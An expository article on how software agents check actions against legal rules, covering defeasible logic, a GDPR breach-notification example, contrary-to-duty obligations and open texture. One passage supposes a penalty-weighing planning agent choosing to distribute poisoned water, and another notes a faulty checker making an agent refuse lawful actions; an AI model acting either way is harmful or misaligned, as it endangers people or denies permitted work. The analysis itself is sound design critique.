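# Legal compliance checking by software agents: matching facts to the conditions of rules

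## What it means to check an action against a legal rule

Legal compliance checking means deciding whether conduct breaks a legal rule. Auditors, police officers and judges do it by reading the rule and looking at the facts. A compliance checker is a program that takes a description of the facts and a set of rules, and reports whether anyone violated a rule. Researchers have built such programs to test a company's procedures against an industry code and to control what people may do with shared data. To stay within the law, a software agent (a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) must run a similar check before it acts.

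Underneath, most of these programs do the same thing. A legal rule has conditions, and the program asks whether the facts meet them.

### The form of a norm

A regulative norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted when certain conditions hold. Boella, Governatori and colleagues (2010), in *A Logical Understanding of Legal Interpretation*, write it like this:

$$b_1, \ldots, b_n \Rightarrow_O l$$

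A norm that imposes an obligation can be written in the form "if $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ hold, then $l$ is obligatory." The $b$'s are the applicability conditions, which must hold for the norm to govern a case, and $l$ is what the norm requires. Prohibitions can be written in the same form, because forbidding an act amounts to requiring its absence. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, takes this equivalence from legal theory. He also points out that nobody can violate a permission, so permissions matter to a checker only indirectly, for instance by showing that there is no contrary duty.

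The stock example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. In the notation of Boella and colleagues it becomes:

$$Vehicle(x),\ Park(y) \Rightarrow_O \neg Enter(x,y)$$

If $x$ is a vehicle and $y$ is a park, then $x$ must not enter $y$. (The conclusion is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless a stronger reason to the contrary turns up.)

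### Four questions about a car

Suppose a woman drives an ordinary family car into a city park at noon. A checker has to answer four questions to decide whether she broke the rule.

1. What happened?
2. Which legal categories do the facts fall under?
3. Does the norm apply?
4. Does the act depart from what the norm requires?

A program can use only the facts in its record to determine what happened. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that polices the use of data and keeps its records in two stores. One holds standing facts, such as that Dr. Smith is a doctor. The other holds events, each with the person who acted, the action, the thing acted on and the time. In the park example, the record might include an object with four wheels and an engine, an area of public lawn, and a crossing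 of the gate at 12:00. If the crossing is missing from the record, no later step can make up for the omission.

That record does not yet establish that the object is a "vehicle" under the rule. Someone has to classify it. As Hart wrote, fact situations "do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded". Classifying the family car takes no effort, and Hart treats an automobile as the plain case. He was less sure about roller skates and aeroplanes, since general terms like "vehicle" have open texture, meaning that their application is clear in central cases and disputable in others.

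Once the facts carry their legal labels, deciding whether the rule applies is nearly mechanical. The object is a vehicle and the place is a park, so both conditions hold. The agent must also check that the rule was in force at the time, since a ban that the council repealed in March does not apply to someone driving in the park in April. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) explicitly requires that the rule was enacted no later than the start of the situation and was not repealed before the situation ended.

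What remains is to compare the act with the requirement. The norm required the car not to enter, and it entered. In symbols, a violation is the combination

$$b_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge b_n \wedge \neg l$$

and a checker needs every part of it. Boella and colleagues stress this: seeing someone do the thing that a norm forbids does not yet establish a violation, because the circumstances must also match the norm's conditions.

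When a rule sets a deadline, there can be a period in which it has been neither fulfilled nor violated. An Australian telecommunications code that Governatori uses as his test case requires a supplier to acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer phones, and within two working days if the customer emails. If the supplier has not acknowledged an email an hour after it arrives, Governatori's checking program, Regorous, marks the obligation as pending. The park rule is never pending, because it applies at every moment and a single entry violates it.

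### The pedestrian

A man then walks through the same gate. The norm does not apply to him because one of its conditions fails: he is not a vehicle. A program that searched the record for entries would flag both him and the driver, since both entered the park. A second driver reaches the gate, reads the sign and turns round. The norm applies to her car, and she complies with it.

| Case | Conditions met? | Enters the park? | Verdict |
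|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives in | Yes | Yes | Violated |
| Car turns back at the gate | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| Pedestrian walks in | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Pedestrian stays outside | No | No | Not applicable |

A checker must never confuse the first and third rows, which describe the same conduct and differ only in the conditions. A program that skips the conditions will wrongly report that the pedestrian broke the rule. If an agent uses that program to decide what it may do, the agent will also refuse lawful actions.

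Formal definitions tend to blur another distinction, between "satisfied" and "not applicable". Akaichi and colleagues define a set of recorded facts as complying with a rule if it includes the required action whenever the rule's condition is met. In their example, a doctor has a duty to sign a patient's diagnostic report. If no report exists, the condition is never met, so the record complies even though no one has signed anything. This is logically sound, because an if-then statement with a false "if" part is true, but it is poor information for a hospital manager, since perfect compliance could mean that doctors signed every report or that there were no reports to sign. Akaichi and colleagues therefore define a separate task, requirements checking, which returns the rules whose conditions the current facts meet.

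Engineers in neighbouring fields adopted separate verdicts some time ago. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a US standard from 2011 for automated tests of computer security settings, distinguishes "pass", "fail" and "notapplicable". It also has "error", for instance when the testing tool lacked the privileges to gather the information it needed. A draft standard for access control from the industry body OASIS likewise allows four decisions, Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. A legal checker needs the same range of answers, including one for when it lacks the information to decide. If the camera at the park gate was broken, for example, reporting "no violation found" would be misleading.

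### Rules that regulate and rules that classify

Classifying something with four wheels and an engine as a "vehicle" also depends on a rule, but of a different kind, called a constitutive rule. It has the form "X counts as Y" and places a plain fact in a legal category. Boella and colleagues, who take this form from the philosopher John Searle, give the example of a rule that makes a bicycle count as a vehicle. Similarly, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid.

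Nobody can disobey a constitutive rule, because it imposes no obligation, but it changes which regulative norms apply to a case. In one of Governatori's examples, a customer who has spent more than 1,000 dollars is typically a premium customer. If a norm also requires a company to answer premium customers within a day, this definition determines which customers the norm covers, and therefore whether a late answer is a breach.

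Real codes contain many definitions. When Governatori and his collaborators translated the complaint-handling section of the telecommunications code by hand, they produced 176 formal rules, 33 of which only defined terms used in other rules. The section relied on roughly 120 entries in the code's list of definitions. A checker that stored only the obligations and prohibitions would therefore lack the definitions that connect them to the facts.

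In the model of Boella and colleagues, the two kinds of rule also differ in who may change them. Only the legislator can add or cancel a regulative norm. A judge hearing a case cannot change the norm, but can revise the constitutive rules that determine whether its conditions are met. For example, a court can decide what counts as a vehicle under the park ban, but the ban itself stays as the council wrote it.

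### When the check happens, and who makes it

The driver's action was checked after the event, but a check can come much earlier. Regorous checks a company's procedure, such as one for handling complaints, at design time, before anyone follows it. The program generates every possible run through the procedure and adds up the effects of each task. After each task, it works out which obligations are in force and marks each one as fulfilled, violated or pending. A procedure fully complies if every run complies, and partially complies if at least one does. In a trial in May and June 2012 with a firm subject to the telecommunications code, Regorous found several places where the firm's existing procedures fell short of the new code, including some that the firm's analysts had not known about. The largest procedure had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and the check took about 40 seconds.

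That trial depended on having a procedure whose runs a program could list, which an agent acting in an open environment doesn't have. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) warn in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* that norms fixed at design time can lose their relevance in such environments, because designers cannot anticipate everything.

The alternative is to check each action just before it happens. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025), which deals with a language for machine-readable usage policies, describes an evaluator that can decide whether a requested action would produce a state of the world that violates a policy. It can also evaluate actions already performed. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), a study of formal logics for choice and obligation, treats a choice as non-compliant whenever performing it entails a violation.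 In its example, Jade has a duty to drive on the left and is thinking of driving on the right. Her plan is logically consistent with her duty, since people can and do drive on the wrong side, so a program that looked only for contradictions between the two would let her go ahead.

Checks during an activity use a log of events. After each recorded event, Regorous can recompute which obligations are in force and the status of each, and an auditor can later have it replay the whole log. Some duties are hard to check until afterwards. For example, Akaichi and colleagues note that it is hard to confirm in real time that someone has permanently deleted a file, but records can be used to confirm it later.

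Who makes the check depends partly on what the agent can do. Kampik and colleagues distinguish norm-unaware agents, which outside systems must keep compliant, from norm-aware agents, which represent the norms and decide for themselves whether to follow them. That decision may depend on the agent's goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. A monitor, whether a program or a person, can watch either kind of agent from outside, but there is usually a higher authority whose verdict carries more weight. Although the NIST format supports automated checking, it has a field in which a human auditor can override the tool's result and must explain how and why. In law the final authority is a court, so an agent's own check is something like a forecast of what a court would find.

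### Norms as barriers and norms as prices

The council could enforce its park rule with steel posts across the gate, or with a sign and a fine. Computer scientists similarly distinguish between hard and soft constraints. When designers build in a norm as a hard constraint, the agent cannot violate it. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, use the established term "regimentation" for this, and observe that it guarantees compliance but greatly restricts what the agent can decide. When a norm works as a soft constraint, the agent can violate it but incurs a penalty.

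When posts keep vehicles out, whoever chooses the gap between them still has to decide what counts as a vehicle. After that, an object's width serves as a proxy for whether it is a vehicle.

Shams and colleagues model an agent that treats norms as soft constraints. In their example, the agent plans for rescuers after an earthquake. Running a hospital, which needs a supply of water, is worth 25 units, and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5 for violating it. Another requires the rescuers to stop distributing water for 2 time units after someone detects poison in it, with a penalty of 10. The agent adds up the value of the goals each plan achieves, subtracts the plan's penalties, and picks a plan with the highest total.

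If no plan could both stop the water and keep the hospital running, keeping the water on would gain 25 and lose 10, for a total of 15, while obeying the norm would gain nothing from the hospital. The agent would therefore choose to hand out poisoned water. The figures are only illustrative, and a designer who noticed the problem would raise the penalty. Still, this kind of agent obeys a norm only when the penalty makes obeying worthwhile, and someone has to decide how large that penalty should be.

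Legal norms are usually soft constraints. Governatori distinguishes obligations and prohibitions from other constraints on a process by the possibility of violating them. A company that breaks one can continue operating and may be able to compensate by paying a penalty. He therefore defines two standards of compliance. A run of the process complies strongly if it violates no norm, and weakly if it compensates for every violation. The driver who enters the park and pays her fine complies only weakly.

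A compliance checker must be able to recognize a violation, which was easy with the family car. According to Boella and colleagues, most logical models of legal reasoning assume that a norm's conditions describe completely when it applies. On that assumption, a program can determine whether the law was broken just by matching the facts to the conditions and comparing the act with the requirement. Boella and colleagues think the assumption is too strong, and they first question it using the example of a woman who rides a bicycle into the park.

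## Matching facts to conditions in a formal logic

The park rule had two conditions and no exceptions, so matching it to the facts took one step. Many legal rules contain an "unless" or an "except where", and some impose a second duty on anyone who breaks the first. A program that handles such rules has to draw conclusions that later information can overturn. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Regorous, the program from the Australian telecommunications trial, uses a version of defeasible logic, which allows conclusions to be overturned.

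### The ingredients of defeasible logic

Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, builds the logic from five ingredients and illustrates them with birds.

- Facts are statements beyond dispute, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- Strict rules have no exceptions. Emus are birds: $emu(X) \rightarrow bird(X)$.
- Defeasible rules, like the park ban, give way to stronger reasons. Birds typically fly: $bird(X) \Rightarrow flies(X)$.
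- Defeaters can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. A heavy animal might not be able to fly: $heavy(X) \leadsto \neg flies(X)$. Heaviness doesn't show that the animal is flightless, but it is enough to stop anyone concluding that it flies.
- The superiority relation ranks rules that conflict. "Birds with broken wings don't fly" outranks "birds fly".

Without that ranking, the two rules about flying would cancel each other out, and a program could not conclude whether the injured bird flies.

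Rules that support the same conclusion can also jointly defeat the rules against it, even if no single rule outranks every opposing rule. For example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which suggests that it is a mammal, but it lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests that it isn't. If the monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, then each opposing rule is outranked by a supporting one, so the platypus counts as a mammal.

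### Proving and blocking a conclusion

A conclusion that follows from facts and strict rules alone is definite. When facts and strict rules leave a statement $q$ open, a program can still prove it defeasibly, which takes three steps:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for $q$ and prove all of its conditions.
2. Show that facts and strict rules alone do not prove the opposite of $q$.
3. Go through every rule for the opposite of $q$, including defeaters. For each one, either show that one of its conditions is unprovable, or find a rule for $q$ that outranks it and whose conditions hold.

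Maher writes $+\partial q$ when this succeeds and $-\partial q$ when the program has shown that it must fail, for example because a rule for the opposite applies and nothing outranks it. The tag $-\partial q$ means only that $q$ is unprovable. To show that $q$ is false, the program would have to prove $\neg q$, which requires a rule or fact that supports $\neg q$.

### A data breach at hour 60 and hour 80

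Article 33(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, sets a deadline, an exception and a follow-up duty for reporting personal data breaches. It applies to a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller that becomes aware of a breach must notify the supervisory authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" afterwards, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. If the notice comes later than 72 hours, it must include reasons for the delay.

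One way to encode this is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{General duty:}\quad & Breach \Rightarrow O(Notify)\\
\text{Low-risk exception:}\quad & RiskUnlikely \Rightarrow \neg O(Notify)\\
\text{Deadline:}\quad & O(Notify),\ Feasible \Rightarrow O(NotifyBy72)\\
\text{Reasons:}\quad & O(Notify),\ Late \Rightarrow O(GiveReasons)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $O(Notify)$ means that the controller has a duty to notify, and one duty can be a condition of another. The low-risk exception takes priority over the general duty. Under a strict rule, a notice sent more than 72 hours after the controller became aware of the breach is late.

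Suppose a hotel chain discovers that someone has copied its guests' passport scans. Its privacy officer records that there is a real risk to the guests and that notifying within 72 hours is feasible. The hotel notifies the authority at hour 60. The program reasons as follows:

1. *Breach* is a fact, so the general duty has its only condition.
2. The low-risk exception is the only rule on the other side. No fact or rule supports *RiskUnlikely*, so the program marks it as unprovable and the exception drops out.
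3. No fact or strict rule establishes that the hotel is free of the duty. $O(Notify)$ therefore holds.
4. *Feasible* is a fact and nothing opposes the deadline rule, so $O(NotifyBy72)$ holds too.
5. *Late* is unprovable, so the hotel owes no reasons.

The program then compares these duties with what the hotel did and reports that the hotel met the deadline. The hotel may still have broken the general duty. If the notice was ready at hour 10 but went unsent for two days, the delay could well be "undue". The four rules above have no predicate for undue delay, and if one were added, someone would still have to decide whether it applied.

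Now suppose the hotel sends its notice at hour 80, with reasons. The program can mark the deadline duty as violated at hour 72, without waiting for a notice. The notice is late, so the duty to give reasons applies, and the hotel satisfies it. The final report shows one violated duty and one satisfied duty.

The result would change if the attacker had also locked the hotel's systems and staff couldn't find out what had happened until hour 75. If the privacy officer enters "not feasible", one condition of the deadline rule isn't met, so the 72-hour duty doesn't apply. The hotel's notice at hour 80 then complies, as long as the delay wasn't undue.

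The logic takes as given *Feasible*, *RiskUnlikely* and the moment the hotel became "aware" of the breach, which is when the deadline starts to run. A privacy officer or another program has to supply these judgements, and any dispute would probably be about them.

The deadline also shows why a checker must distinguish two kinds of duty. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) calls a duty an achievement obligation if its content must hold at least once while the duty is in force, and a maintenance obligation if it must hold at every instant. Notifying the authority is an achievement obligation, so the hotel can't violate it until the deadline passes. The park ban is a maintenance obligation. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) also separates duties that hold at one point in time from duties that persist over an interval.

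An exception can also be written as a condition of the rule itself. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule language close to English, in which one rule for a care robot reads "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". Before reasoning with the rule, the method turns the "unless" into an ordinary condition that the patient is *not* underdressed. This makes the rule simpler to analyse, but anyone who adds an exception later has to change the rule's conditions. With a superiority relation, they can add a separate rule and rank it above the old one.

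### When the risk is unknown

Suppose instead that the hotel can't tell whether the intruder copied the scans or only opened their folder. The hotel has sent no notice by hour 72, and the record contains nothing about risk.

One option is to treat as false whatever the program can't prove. The agent that Shams and colleagues designed for earthquake rescue does this. It describes each state of the world by listing what is true, and everything not on the list counts as false. Defeasible logic gives a similar result here. *RiskUnlikely* is unprovable, so the exception doesn't apply, just as when the privacy officer had found a real risk. The duty therefore stands, and the hotel has violated the deadline.

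The other option is to leave the risk unknown and report that the verdict is undetermined. A recital (an explanatory passage in the regulation's preamble), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports the stricter treatment. It says the controller should give notice within 72 hours where feasible unless it is "able to demonstrate" that a risk is unlikely, which a hotel can't do if it doesn't know the risk.

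Applying the same convention to every missing fact would be a mistake, because the effect of a missing fact depends on where its predicate appears in the rules.

| Missing from the record | Its role in the encoding | Result if unproved counts as false |
|---|---|---|
| *RiskUnlikely* | Exception | The duty to notify stands |
| *Feasible* | Condition of the deadline | No 72-hour deadline |
| *Breach* | Condition of the general duty | No duty to notify |

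A hotel that never considers whether it could notify in time would escape the deadline, which the legislature can't have wanted. An encoder could prevent this by making the deadline the default and "not feasible" an exception to it. The two versions give different results only when nobody has recorded whether timely notice was feasible, so choosing between them in effect assigns the burden of proof.

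A verdict of compliant or non-compliant doesn't show whether a program treated a missing fact as false. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) defines an action as compliant with a Japanese privacy rule if it falls within the stated purpose, if the person consented beforehand, or if an exception applies, and as non-compliant "otherwise". If a program reads a missing consent record as no consent, it classes the action as non-compliant unless one of the other two conditions is met. The paper also describes PROLEG, a legal reasoning framework based on the programming language Prolog. PROLEG models exceptions explicitly instead of using negation as failure, the convention that a statement counts as false when the program fails to prove it.

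Evidence can also conflict. If one consultant tells the hotel that a risk is unlikely and another tells it the opposite, two equally ranked rules cancel each other out, and *RiskUnlikely* is unprovable, just as when there was no evidence. A manager would want to know which had happened, since a lack of evidence calls for an investigation and a conflict calls for someone to settle it. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by recording support for and against each fact separately, so a fact can have positive support, negative support, neither or both. Its representation is meant for checking designs against technical standards before final testing, when documents and expert notes often disagree.

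### Duties that arise from a violation

If the hotel could have met the deadline but didn't, its duty to give reasons works as a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because another obligation was violated. These obligations are common in law, and simple logics of obligation handle them badly.

The classic demonstration comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's 1963 article *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, which *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) still lists among its references. In the usual telling, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. In standard deontic logic, which adds an operator $O$ for "it ought to be that" to classical logic, this becomes:

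$$O(go), \quad O(go \rightarrow tell), \quad \neg go \rightarrow O(\neg tell), \quad \neg go$$

The first two formulas yield $O(tell)$, and the last two yield $O(\neg tell)$. Standard deontic logic assumes that nobody has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. The formulas therefore contradict each other, even though the four English sentences describe an ordinary situation.

Rewriting the conditionals doesn't help. If the second sentence becomes $go \rightarrow O(tell)$, it follows from the fact that he doesn't go, just as a hospital with no reports to sign complies with the duty to sign them. The formula then adds nothing to the story, though the English sentence clearly does. If the third becomes $O(\neg go \rightarrow \neg tell)$, it follows from his duty to go, and no longer implies that he has a duty not to tell if he stays at home.

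The same problem could arise for the hotel. Suppose controllers that report on time must leave the "reasons for delay" box on the authority's form empty. A program using standard deontic logic could then derive that a hotel that reports late must both fill in the box and leave it empty.

Defeasible rules avoid the contradiction because each one applies only when its conditions hold. The instruction to leave the box empty applies only if the notice was on time. At hour 80 that condition fails, so the program derives only the duty to give reasons.

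An encoder still has to decide exactly what triggers the second duty. Governatori gives the example of a privacy law that lets someone who illegally collected personal information make up for it by destroying the information unread. The trigger there must be the violation, because if it were the collection, people who had collected information lawfully under a court order would have to destroy it too. Under Article 33(1), by contrast, lateness triggers the duty to give reasons, even if meeting the deadline wasn't feasible and the hotel violated nothing.

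The article also doesn't state that giving reasons compensates for a missed deadline. If an encoder treats giving reasons as compensation, the result at hour 80 will be weak compliance rather than a violation. Governatori accepts that some duties may look like compensation without legally compensating for anything.

### Can temporal logic express norms?

Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL) to check software, and sometimes traffic rules. LTL describes what happens along a sequence of states. The formula $G\,p$ means that $p$ holds now and at every later moment, and $F\,p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later moment. LTL has mature tools, so it would be convenient to write legal norms in it.

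Governatori argues that linear temporal logic (LTL) might not be suitable, using a fictional privacy act with three sections. The first forbids collecting personal information ($A$) without a court order ($C$). The second excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it ($B$). The third forbids collecting medical information ($D$) unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

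A firm without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of the personal information, but doesn't mean that the firm ever had permission to collect it. Collecting the medical information was therefore illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed, though he calls this only a "pseudo empirical" check.

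In his LTL version, a prohibition becomes "this never happens" and a permission becomes "this happens at some point". The link between the two prohibitions becomes:

$$G\neg A \rightarrow G\neg D$$

If the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information. But the firm did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the formula does not restrict $D$. The firm's conduct therefore satisfies every formula and wrongly counts as compliant.

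Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. Permission to do something is very different from a prediction that it will happen. They write a formula for each possible verdict: fully compliant, weakly compliant and violating. The one for violations is:

$$F(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg F B)))$$

The formula holds if, at some moment, there is no court order and the firm either collects medical information or collects personal information without destroying it then or later. Governatori's firm meets this condition. Exactly one of the three formulas holds for every possible sequence of events.

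Governatori had already conceded that he had refuted only one translation and that using $F$ for permission is likely to cause problems, but he complained that LTL offers no better candidate. He also objected in advance to sorting sequences into lawful and unlawful and then writing formulas to fit, because people would have to do the legal reasoning before the program started.

Alechina and colleagues are right about what LTL can express, but their reply doesn't fully answer that objection. Section 3 of the act mentions permission, while their formula mentions only a court order, so a person had to work out that a court order is the only source of permission. If the legislature later let firms collect personal information with the customer's consent, someone would have to rewrite all three formulas. In a defeasible encoding, they could add one rule granting the new permission, and the rule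 about medical information would reflect it automatically.

LTL may not be the only logic with this problem. Governatori remarks that the paradox is easy to replicate in standard deontic logic, though he doesn't show how. He traces it to compensated violations, which leave the world in a state that is still more or less legal. If a logic counts an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state, it will also count the original violation as permitted. He conjectures that logics of this kind have their own versions of the paradox, but adds that confirming this would require careful analysis of the existing ones.

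### How much computation a check takes

Maher proves that a program can find every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory, one without variables, in time proportional to the theory's size. His method first rewrites the theory without defeaters or rankings, which lengthens it by at most a constant factor, and then simplifies it step by step, collecting conclusions along the way. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) notes that the related logics it compares also have linear complexity. Reasoning in most other propositional logics that let new information overturn a conclusion is much slower in the worst case.

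Real rules have variables because they apply to any controller and any breach. A program can replace each rule with one copy for every combination of individuals, but a rule about pairs of people in a database of 1,000 then becomes a million rules. The running time is still linear in the number of rules, but there are now many more of them. With unrestricted variables, a program can eventually find any conclusion that follows from the rules, but it may search forever for one that doesn't.

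Whole business processes are harder to check because they branch. A design-time check has to cover every possible run, while an audit covers only runs that have already happened. A procedure with 12 independent yes-or-no decisions can have up to 4,096 possible runs, and one with 40 can have more than a trillion.

A well-designed program can often avoid listing all the runs, but probably not always. In a procedure where each decision sets one statement to true or false, norms might forbid finishing with certain combinations, such as "$p_1$ false, $p_2$ true and $p_3$ false". Checking whether any run complies with every norm then means checking whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long logical formula. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Checking whether all runs comply is hard for a similar reason, because the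 program has to establish that no run breaks a norm. Regorous took 40 seconds to check a procedure with 41 tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't show how long a procedure with more branching would take.

### Comparing the checkers

Researchers have compared six ways of running compliance checks on the same example, a licence to evaluate a product. The six were SPINdle, which uses defeasible logic; PROLEG; answer set programming; the related system DLV; the argumentation tool Arg2P; and SHACL, a language for validating web data. The researchers broke the licence down into three prohibitions, three permissions and two obligations. A licensee that published its evaluation without approval had to remove it, which compensated for the violation. The researchers encoded the licence for each reasoner and ran the encodings on artificial datasets of increasing size.

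No reasoner had everything a legal checker needs. SPINdle, perhaps the best known, accepts only rules without variables, and its public version has no operator for compensation. Regorous handles compensation, but its source code isn't public. The researchers concluded that combining the strengths of the reasoners in one standard framework would take much more work.

The test was also easier than applying Article 33(1). The original licence gave the licensee 24 hours to remove the evaluation, but the researchers dropped this time limit to simplify the comparison. Their datasets specified who did what in every action, so the test didn't show how the reasoners handle cases where those facts are missing.

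Time limits cause trouble for some web languages. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) reports a criticism by Anim, Robaldo and Wyner that some norms require a program to reason about time or calculate totals across many records. The query language SPARQL supports both, but OWL, a language for defining categories, and one type of SHACL rule do not.

### What a formal verdict guarantees

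If the program works as designed, its verdict is correct relative to the encoded rules and the supplied facts. For defeasible logic, Maher cites a proof that no theory can make the same statement both provable and unprovable. The hotel can therefore rely on the program not to find a duty both provable and unprovable. The hotel can also trace a verdict to the rules and facts that produced it.

The guarantee doesn't cover the encoding of the legal text into logic. In the licence comparison, the text didn't settle what a licensee should do when one clause required it to publish and another forbade it. The researchers had to add a priority between the two clauses, which they disclosed. Every reasoner could then compute the right answer from the encoded rules, but that answer depended on a priority that wasn't in the licence.

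Software can catch some encoding mistakes. The tool from Feng and colleagues checks for rules that conflict, repeat each other, restrict a system too much or fail to address a concern. In nine case studies with 233 rules, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used it to find 62 problems. But if someone had typed 27 hours instead of 72 in the GDPR example, the rules would still be consistent, and the mistake would be found only if a person or program compared them with the regulation.

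A faithful encoding can also go out of date. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection and incident reporting (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), controllers would have 96 hours to report a breach and would have to report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk". The hotel's notice at hour 80 would then be on time.

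The proposed wording could also reverse the result when the risk is unknown. Low risk is an exception under the current article, so a program that can't prove low risk concludes that the duty stands. The proposed wording would instead make high risk a condition of the duty, so a program that can't prove high risk would conclude that there is no duty. The current text still applies. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

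## Turning legal categories into code

In the data breach example, the hotel's privacy officer had to enter *RiskUnlikely* and *Feasible* before the program could use them. Someone has to do the same for *Vehicle* in the park rule. *Vehicle* is only a symbol to the program, so the verdicts would be identical if the encoder had called it *P17* throughout.

In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) call such symbols "uninterpreted constants" and show how they can hide a mistake. In their example, one rule requires a system to mute notifications when its battery runs low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees at once that muting defeats the warning, but existing checking tools found no conflict because nothing in the rules connected the two actions.

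For the park rule, the missing connection is a constitutive rule. An encoder might try this one:

$$Wheels(x),\ Engine(x) \Rightarrow Vehicle(x)$$

A rule that defines a vehicle as something with an engine classifies a family car correctly, but it also counts a motorised wheelchair as a vehicle and misses a horse-drawn carriage. The encoder can add more rules, but each one brings in new words that may need their own definitions. "Engine", for example, may need a definition that settles whether an electric scooter's motor counts. At some point, someone has to decide whether a word applies without defining it further.

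### Core and penumbra

Hart called the clear cases of an open-textured term like "vehicle" its core, and the disputable ones its penumbra. According to *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), Hart would have an interpreter simply apply the word in the core, but in the penumbra she has to use discretion, and can draw on the social context or the goals behind the rule. If there is evidence that the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, the ban on vehicles might cover bicycles as well as cars, but it wouldn't cover tricycles.

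Caputo also mentions an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, which raises a different problem. The ambulance is certainly a vehicle. Any doubt about banning it comes from the rule's purpose, so a better definition of "vehicle" wouldn't resolve it.

The penumbra shrinks as courts decide cases. Once a court has held that tricycles may enter, later courts can compare new objects with the tricycle and with other objects already ruled on. Caputo describes this as a kind of triangulation among precedents. An encoder can add each decision to the program as a constitutive rule, such as "a tricycle does not count as a vehicle". That rule settles the next case about an ordinary tricycle, but somebody still has to judge whether a 200-kilogram electric cargo tricycle is more like the tricycle or more like the car.

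Open texture is easy to confuse with ambiguity and vagueness, which have simpler remedies. A word is ambiguous if it has separate meanings. An encoder can give each meaning its own symbol, such as *RiverBank* and *MoneyBank* for "bank", and the remaining work is to determine which one the legislature meant. A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary on some scale. A legislature can replace a vague word like "heavy" with a weight in kilograms.

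Neither remedy removes open texture. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as anything on wheels that carries a person faster than 10 kilometres an hour. The word now has one meaning and a numerical threshold. Then a company sends a delivery robot through the park at 25 kilometres an hour, carrying only groceries. The definition excludes the robot, though the council might well have included it had anyone thought of delivery robots. Drafters can only consider the kinds of thing they know about or can imagine, so they can't rule out such cases.

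The same word can also cover different things in different laws. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, point out that the United States Code, the collection of US federal statutes, defines "child" several dozen times. In inheritance law a child is a relative, and for buying alcohol it is someone below a certain age. A 40-year-old daughter is a child under one and an adult under the other. A constitutive rule therefore needs a record of where it applies:

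$$\text{in context } c,\ X \text{ counts as } Y$$

A bicycle could then count as a vehicle under a road traffic act but not under the park rule. Some of the apparent uncertainty about a word disappears once the encoder specifies which law is meant, but people can still disagree about whether a bicycle is a vehicle under the park rule. An encoder who uses one dictionary of legal terms for every statute will get some definitions wrong.

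### Leaving hard questions to a person

People agree on how a legal term applies in many cases, so a program could decide those and pass the rest to a person. For the park rule, it would need a list of things that clearly are vehicles and a list of things that clearly aren't. It would return "undetermined" for anything on neither list.

$$Car(x) \Rightarrow Vehicle(x) \qquad Pedestrian(x) \Rightarrow \neg Vehicle(x)$$

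This is better than guessing, but the program still needs a way to separate easy questions from hard ones. If a camera labels a child's pedal car as a "car", the program will find it on the first list and report a violation as certain. A lawyer would notice that the case was odd. To make the program detect such cases, an encoder would have to predict the ways a case can be odd, which is much the same problem as writing the definition.

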